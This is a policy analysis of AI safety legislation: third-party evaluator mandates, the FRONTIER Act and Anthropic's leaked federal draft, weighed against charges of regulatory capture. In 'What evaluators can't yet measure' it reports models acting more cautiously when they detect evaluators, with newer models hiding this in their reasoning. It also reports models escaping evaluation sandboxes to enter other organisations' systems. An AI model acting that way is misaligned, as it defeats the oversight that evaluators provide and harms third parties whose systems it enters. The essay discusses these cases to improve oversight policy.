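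Illinois's audit requirement appears to have come from safety advocates, not from a company hoping to burden its rivals. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says advocates had also sought mandatory audits in California and New York, where the provision failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, across the states, the most demanding bills failed and more modest ones mirroring industry practice became law. Lobbying could explain that pattern, but so could legislators preferring duties already shown to be workable.

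The Massachusetts amendment addresses the weakness in Illinois's standard. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's most capable models would assess every category of catastrophic risk. The evaluator would also judge whether the company's latest risk report was complete and well reasoned, and whether its redactions were appropriate. A company could no longer pass by keeping a weak promise, because the evaluator could report that the promise was weak.

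The risk report would have to cover models the company uses only internally, if they are materially more capable than anything it has released. This addresses harm that models could cause before release.

Evaluators would publish their own reports, so a developer couldn't withhold an unfavourable one. Evaluators would also have to tell the attorney general who funds them and what other work they have recently done for the developer. The developer could pay market rates but couldn't make the fee depend on the findings. The attorney general would also seek public or pooled funding and could publish ratings of evaluators for rigour and track record. These provisions come close to Gujarat's central payment without requiring it, and the developer would still choose who tests its models.

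The amendment doesn't require a developer to change, delay or withdraw a model, even if an evaluation finds that it is dangerous. If evaluators reported that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to publish a link to the report but could go on selling the model. Pressure from customers and the press might stop it, and prosecutors or other legislators could use the findings, but the amendment gives none of these people the power to act. A modest fix would be to require the developer either to correct a serious danger by a deadline or to explain to the attorney general why it disagrees.

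*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding but announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

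The companies have since agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring their auditors and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for their safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start work before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against.

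The accord is not a barrier to entry because it binds only its signatories, and only morally. The danger is that legislators may come to treat a promise to hire an auditor as a substitute for a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks presented the accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The accord's text allows for later laws. To check whether it delays them, an analyst can watch whether its signatories cite it when they oppose a bill.

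### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, makes the opposite choice on almost every point. Its evaluators would serve a regulator that could block a dangerous model, whereas none of the other three arrangements guarantees that findings reach someone with the power to act on them.

The developer also couldn't choose a lenient evaluator. But the evaluators would answer to politicians, who have their own interests. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division, had been reporting informally to a White House office. An administration could use such a channel to favour one developer or punish another. This risk would be lower if evaluators had fixed terms and had to record their findings before anyone in the White House saw them.

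Evaluators who work inside a company may also befriend the people whose work they assess. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. He was talking about Amodei's plan for embedded outside evaluators, but government evaluators could befriend staff too. Bank regulators rotate examiners between banks partly for this reason.

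Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. An evaluator who never enters the building may stay independent but learn very little. Rotating evaluators keeps much of this access and gives them less time to become friends with company staff, but they leave just as they begin to understand the company's systems.

The draft's effect on competition depends on whether the government has enough evaluators. If a challenger has to wait two months for a team while the leader has one permanently on site, the wait has the same effect as the licensing delay described earlier. Funding a team for each covered company would prevent this, and it is probably affordable because there are so few companies at the frontier.

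### What evaluators can't yet measure

All of these plans assume that a competent evaluator can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, but evidence from 2026 gives reason to be cautious about that assumption.

In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the average effects on the models' behaviour were small, but when the user seemed to work for an AI company, they tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

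A model that recognises an evaluator may therefore behave more carefully than it would with a criminal. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what models do when they don't appear to be under observation. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, answers that checking random conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, and a mandate should fund both this sampling and tests that look for problems in advance. Evaluators should also report whether and how they disguised their tests.

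Testing can cause harm too. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. A law that requires more tests by more organisations will create more chances for such incidents. Evaluators therefore need security standards at least as strict as the developer's, but none of the summaries of SB 315 mentions a security standard for evaluators.

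These problems cast more doubt on a good result than on a bad one. If evaluators find that a model helps novices plan an attack, the danger is real even if the test was crude. But a model that passes may be safe, or may have behaved well because of who seemed to be asking. A law can reasonably let a bad result stop a release without treating a good one as proof of safety or as a defence in court.

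### The supply of evaluators

No standard yet defines a rigorous audit of a frontier model, and few people could carry one out. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand. The people who qualify can usually earn more by building models.

A rough calculation suggests that the shortage would make it hard for evaluators to be both financially independent of developers and familiar with their systems. Suppose Massachusetts's rule covered eight developers, each needing three evaluations a year, and a good team took two months to do each one. Four teams working all year could do the 24 evaluations. But a team that did all the evaluations for two developers would get half its income from each, and the amendment forbids evaluators from depending financially on a developer. If the team instead did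 one evaluation for each of six developers, no client would provide more than a sixth of its income, but it would have to learn a new company's systems every two months.

Delaying the start of mandatory evaluations is a reasonable response to a shortage of evaluators. MultiState points out that Illinois's 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Evaluations under the Massachusetts amendment would start as early as January 2027, though the state would also support new organisations that want to become evaluators.

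Evaluators profit from a mandate, just as AI companies might. Desai argues that the White House accord needs minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on quality. She discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. Another auditor makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). According to its summary, a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut.

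They may well be right about quality. The accord defines neither who counts as an auditor nor what independence means, so a cheap, lenient audit would satisfy it. But qualifications can keep out competitors in auditing just as licences kept out casket sellers. Requiring accreditation that only established assurance firms hold might exclude the small research groups that know most about how models misbehave, and raise the price of audits for every developer. Desai herself warns against making assurance too expensive for smaller companies. Under the test from Step 1, the required training should teach someone to find a dangerous capability. Finding a fault deliberately planted in a model would be a better qualification than years in the profession.

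Anthropic's leaked federal bill is looser. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

### Why the companies split over Massachusetts

In September, The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the leading developers disagreed about the four-monthly evaluations. Anthropic and safety groups supported the proposal, and OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to legislators on 18 and 19 August to say the state should copy Illinois instead. The bill was then before a conference committee,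 which settles differences between the two chambers.

The split is evidence against one version of the capture charge and for another. The first version is that the leaders want evaluations in order to keep out entrants. If that were true, all three should have liked the proposal. If the chance that two of them would oppose it is 20% when the charge is true and 50% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.4, which lowers a starting probability of 20% to about 9%.

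The other charge is that Anthropic wants the rule in order to burden its closest rivals. If that were true, we would expect a split. If the chance of a split is 80% when this charge is true and 40% when it is false, seeing one raises the charge's probability from the same starting point of 20% to 33%. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would make this charge more likely and the first less likely, so an accuser has to specify which one they mean.

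Anthropic may have an advantage, though. In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to what the company's own risk teams have, along with the right to publish. If Anthropic meant to do this anyway, a mandate would add less to its costs than to those of a rival with no such plans. The fees are trivial for companies this size. The findings matter more, because a published report that one company's model is more dangerous than another's could sway business customers.

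But the public would gain from that kind of competition. To show capture, an accuser would need to find a clause that helps Anthropic at the public's expense, such as one requiring a testing method that only Anthropic uses. The July amendment has no such clause. It lets evaluators choose their methods and requires them to disclose what they did.

OpenAI's request to copy Illinois deserves the same scrutiny. It would keep the check on whether companies follow their plans but remove the requirement for outsiders to test what the models can do. There are legitimate reasons to want this, including a single standard across states and the shortage of evaluators, and a company might oppose a badly designed rule as readily as a good one. If the final text drops the evaluations, an analyst should look for the committee's reasons and ask whether a later start or fewer evaluations would have addressed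 them. If the committee considered neither option, the removal would look more like corrosive capture than caution.

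## A full worked case: Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Under the draft, outside evaluators would examine frontier models, and the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous one. The draft would also override some state AI safety laws.

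Safety advocates, who often side with Anthropic, attacked the draft at once. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry", and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Within three days Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On 7 December Dario Amodei acknowledged mistakes. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports him saying that some congressional offices had asked for the text, his team had gone beyond its task, and he had not read the document.

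The leak passes the authenticity check from Step 4. Bot Mutiny reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and described it as the policy framework the company had been promoting since June, in bill form.

### Step 1: From a dangerous model to a blocked release

The draft lists three sources of harm: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model that escapes its developer's control. The government could block a model only if one of these posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

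Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Four things have to happen before anyone can stop it:

1. An evaluator finds the danger. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings.
2. The evaluator reports it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
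3. The department petitions a federal court and makes its own detailed case.
4. The judge agrees to block the model.

The first link is weak because evaluators could certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Most of the Gujarat factories' auditors gave in to the same temptation.

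The 72-hour deadline is looser than it sounds, because it runs from the end of the assessment. If an assessment takes two months and the danger appears in the first week, the evaluator could say nothing for seven weeks and still report on time.

In court, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The department therefore couldn't rely on the evaluator's report alone and would need its own experts. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model alone. A sensible judge would consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the petition, but a developer's lawyers would point out that Congress had listed only the harm from an order.

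They would also argue about what counts as "imminent". Someone making a weapon might need a year of laboratory work after getting the model's help, so an attack could still be far off when the model is released. But if the developer is publishing the weights, the release day is the last day an order could help.

As Cimino says, the numbers in the draft's harm thresholds come from California law. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and report, whereas under the draft the government can't act unless the threatened harm meets them. A cyberattack on hospitals that threatened 40 lives and $900 million in damage would not meet them.

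The formula from the section on evaluations shows how these weaknesses combine. Suppose self-certified evaluators detect 40% of dangerous models, 90% of those findings reach the department, and the court acts in time in half the cases:

0.40 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 18%

If better evaluators detected 60%, the result would be 27%. If the evaluators stayed the same but a faster procedure worked in 80% of cases, it would be 29%. With both changes, it would be 43%. These invented figures illustrate how fixing only the evaluators or only the court would leave most dangerous models on the market.

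Other parts of the draft are better. Hashim, who is otherwise scathing, says it has good provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of building their successors. These hazards arise inside the company, before there is a release to block.

The draft targets the right hazards but gives the government a poor means of stopping a release. About 80% confidence in this verdict on fit seems right. The verdict would change if the draft let the judge suspend a model while the case was pending, or if its definition of "imminent" covered the publication of weights.

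### Step 2: The FRONTIER Act as the alternative

The obvious design to compare it with is the Great American AI Act, which was already before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 4 June, after the staff trip to Austin. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names four more members, from both parties, who joined them. The draft covered much more than frontier models, including workforce training and fraud, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that it borrowed text from several earlier bills.

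In July the two sponsors turned one part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. When Anthropic's critics called the leaked draft weaker, they were comparing it with this July version. Trahan has since revised the bill.

| Clause | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' qualifications | Register and certify themselves | Need a licence, which the government can revoke |
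| Deadline for reporting imminent danger | 72 hours after the assessment ends | 72 hours after the evaluator identifies the danger |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards |
| State laws | Overrides those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides those on the same three subjects |
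| Later standards | Only through a new act of Congress | The department sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year |
| Security, containment and automated research | Stronger, in Hashim's judgement | Covers security of weights, loss of control and internal use |

The licence is the clearest improvement. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an evaluator applying for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing developers' safeguards. It would lose the licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem, recommended a sufficient fix and been ignored. An evaluator would therefore risk its licence by being lenient, but have some protection if a client ignored its advice. This reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because developers would still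 choose their own evaluators.

Its standard could also be lenient in practice, because it accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator could pass a very dangerous model by predicting large enough benefits.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of blocking order. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and normally requires notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day. A leading developer that earns $15 billion a year from its newest model makes about $41 million a day from it, so the criminal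 penalties for wilful violations may be the better deterrent.

Anthropic argues in its defence that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino compares the court procedure to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. The company has reason to worry. In June the administration used export controls to take its two best models off the market for 19 days without publishing a finding, whereas a court would have made officials produce their evidence.

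Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake about a frontier model may be permanent. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards. He adds that even the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

Part of this disagreement is arithmetic. Blocking first is the better policy if:

p × H > (1 − p) × L

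Here p is the chance that the government is right about the danger, H is the expected harm if a dangerous model stays available during the court case, and L is the loss from blocking a safe one. Suppose the case takes 30 days and blocking a safe model for that long costs $1.2 billion, so L is $1.2 billion. If a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe in that time, H is $10 billion, and blocking first is better if p is above about 11%. If the danger is instead a 10% chance of a $1 billion cyberattack, H is $100 million, and blocking first is better only if p is above 92%.

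So Mowshowitz is right about the worst catastrophes, and Cimino has a case about those near the lower end of what the bill covers. FRONTIER doesn't fully address the company's worry either. A provisional order could last more than twice as long as the June suspension, and the president can fire the official who issues it without cause.

A combination of the two would probably work better than either alone. The Secretary could block a model for a week, after which only a judge could extend the order. This would let officials stop a release in an emergency, but they would have to go to a judge before they could do a company lasting damage. Under the workplace law, an order issued without notice similarly expires after five days.

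The two texts also differ in how they can change. The Foundation for American Innovation praises FRONTIER for licensing evaluators rather than writing technical standards into law, because methods will improve. Anthropic's draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, argues that a law overriding state rules should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

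FRONTIER would let the department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training let smaller companies build dangerous models, only Congress could extend the rules to them. The bill also gives one new official 180 days to write three sets of rules, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises how little detail the bill provides about the office that would do the work.

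The July version of FRONTIER would probably protect the public from a dangerous release better than Anthropic's draft would (about 85% confidence). Adding Anthropic's clauses on security, containment and automated research would improve it further. A lack of funding is the main thing that could reverse this verdict. If Congress left the new office without money for staff, evaluators would wait for licences and the Secretary would have nobody to assess their warnings.

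### Step 3: Who pays and who gains

FRONTIER divides companies by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending must publish a safety framework and have a yearly compliance audit. The continuing outside evaluation applies to developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The leader from Step 3, with $30 billion in annual revenue, would almost certainly have all these duties. If the challenger earned $600 million and spent $400 million on AI each year, its totals over three years would be $1.8 billion in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending. It would need the framework and the audit but not the evaluation. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the bill's supporters say that this approach spares smaller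 innovators, which is largely true for a company like the challenger. But it also spares a laboratory that has spent $2 billion of its investors' money and sold almost nothing, however dangerous its model is.

Anthropic's draft is poorly suited to keeping rivals out. Self-certified evaluators would probably be cheap, whereas a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would ask for accreditation, long reviews and a costly testing method. The draft's main benefit to a leading company is protection from the government.

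If half of the leader's revenue comes from its newest model, losing that model for 19 days costs roughly $780 million. Cutting the yearly chance of such an order from 10% to 2% might then be worth about $62 million a year, far more than the $5 million compliance duty in Step 3. A challenger with only one product might not survive a mistaken order, so it could value the protection of a judge's approval even more than the leader does. The draft makes all such orders harder to get, which serves the public when an order is mistaken but not when it is justified.

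How much harder is uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, writes that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. But Cimino says the draft leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. If he is right, the administration could repeat what it did in June, and the draft would protect Anthropic much less than its critics or its own lawyers might suppose. FRONTIER also has an exclusivity clause, which makes its orders the only federal means of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

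Preemption is the other possible benefit, and it affects companies in two ways. First, it reduces paperwork costs. Suppose three states each impose a different requirement that costs $2 million to meet, and a federal law replaces them with a single $2 million requirement. Each company saves $4 million, which is 0.67% of the challenger's revenue and 0.013% of the leader's, so uniform rules help the challenger more relative to its revenue. The saving would be small at present because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are already much alike.

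Preemption also stops states from passing stricter laws, and this is incumbents' largest potential gain. States aim their frontier laws at the largest developers, so those developers benefit when the laws are removed. Under Anthropic's draft, Massachusetts could not require an outside evaluation every four months, and the federal duty that applied instead would allow an unvetted evaluator. A federal law that only set minimum requirements would not have this effect, because states could still go further. The value of preemption to the industry is roughly the cost of the state duties it removes, including those that states would probably have passed, minus the cost of the federal duties.

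The Great American AI Act shows that a ceiling on state law can spoil an otherwise good bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the act placed a three-year restriction on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but thought the preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

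FRONTIER's July version narrowed the ceiling to disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December Trahan's revised version no longer overrode stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft kept the July ceiling and also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. But it left child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, and Cimino says it preserved state common law on liability, so victims could still sue. That makes the draft much less generous to the industry than the immunity Zephyr Teachout had warned about.

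On cost and advantage, the draft would shield covered companies from enforcement and do little to keep rivals out (about 75% confidence). A clause extending the evaluations to small developers would weaken this conclusion, especially if evaluators charged everyone the same fee.

### Step 4: What happened between June and October

Nobody disputes who wrote the draft, so it is more useful to compare it with the policy it was supposed to put into law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, opposes preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the company's own proposals, and says that even then preemption should be "surgical".

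The October text was broader than that. Cimino largely conceded this when he promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Amodei's remark about his team going beyond its task also suggests the text was too broad, but we can infer little from it about intent. The company acts through its staff, and Amodei can't vouch for their reasons because he hadn't read the bill.

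There are at least three possible explanations for the change. Anthropic may have wanted to escape state laws, or its staff may have drafted carelessly. Or they may have been bargaining, since Cimino says some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law unless it also constrains regulation. Mowshowitz calls it a very bad sign that Anthropic offered this text as a template, because it suggests the company would accept a compromise he considers unacceptable.

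In September Anthropic supported the Massachusetts evaluations, which OpenAI and Google opposed and which Anthropic's own federal draft would have overridden. This is evidence against a plan to escape state rules, because a company trying to avoid such duties would be unlikely to campaign for them unless it expected Congress to cancel them. Carelessness is a simpler explanation for the contradiction than such a plan.

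The critics have interests too. Encode helped bring about SB 53, one of the laws the draft would replace, so Calvin had a reason to defend that law. But his point about the one-sided harm clause is correct, as anyone can check by reading the clause.

FRONTIER deserves the same treatment, given the Austin trip that preceded its parent bill. Between June and July, the sponsors narrowed the subjects on which they would override state laws. The trip's hosts opposed those laws and would have asked for the opposite. But the official summary of the July version doesn't mention the three-year limit, and dropping that limit would have suited the hosts very well.

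Anthropic almost certainly wrote the draft, and it is about 85% likely that the draft has had no appreciable effect on the text of any other bill so far. The December bills moved away from it, especially on preemption. A future bill that required judges to decide "without deference" and listed only the harms of blocking a model would change the estimate of the draft's influence, because few drafters would come up with both on their own.

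### Step 5: A shield, but not yet capture

The draft only partly fits the hazards it addresses, and it favours covered companies mainly at the expense of the public rather than of their rivals. If Congress had passed it because Anthropic asked, it would have been a good candidate for corrosive capture. But Carpenter and Moss count something as capture only if regulation actually shifts. No member of Congress has introduced the draft and no rule has changed because of it, so the charge of capture fails for now (about 95% confidence).

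Whether Anthropic attempted it is a separate question. Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. This is plausible, but a company can want protection from arbitrary officials without wanting to endanger anyone. The accusation worth testing is that Anthropic knowingly gave up public safety to protect itself.

Suppose the draft had a 60% chance of containing its one-sided clauses if that accusation is true and a 20% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that the company had a 30% chance of supporting Massachusetts if the accusation is true and a 50% chance if it is false, a ratio of 0.6. Together, these clues raise the probability that the accusation is true from a starting value of 20% to about 31%. Cimino's promise to revise the text barely changes this estimate, because an embarrassed company would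 make that promise whether or not the fault was deliberate.

The revision will be much more informative. It will also go to a different Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects tougher oversight once Democrats take control of both houses in January. The company's correspondence with the offices that requested the draft would also help, by showing whether they asked for the court clause or only for the framework in legal language.

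If the new text lets judges weigh both sides and leaves states the powers Cimino described, carelessness or bargaining will look like the better explanation. If it keeps the one-sided harm clause, Anthropic can no longer say that nobody noticed. Someone who thought a company that wrote the clause deliberately was six times as likely to keep it as one that wrote it by oversight would then raise the probability that it was deliberate from 31% to 73%. If that text became law, Congress would do better to replace it than to repair it, because a stronger design is already available.
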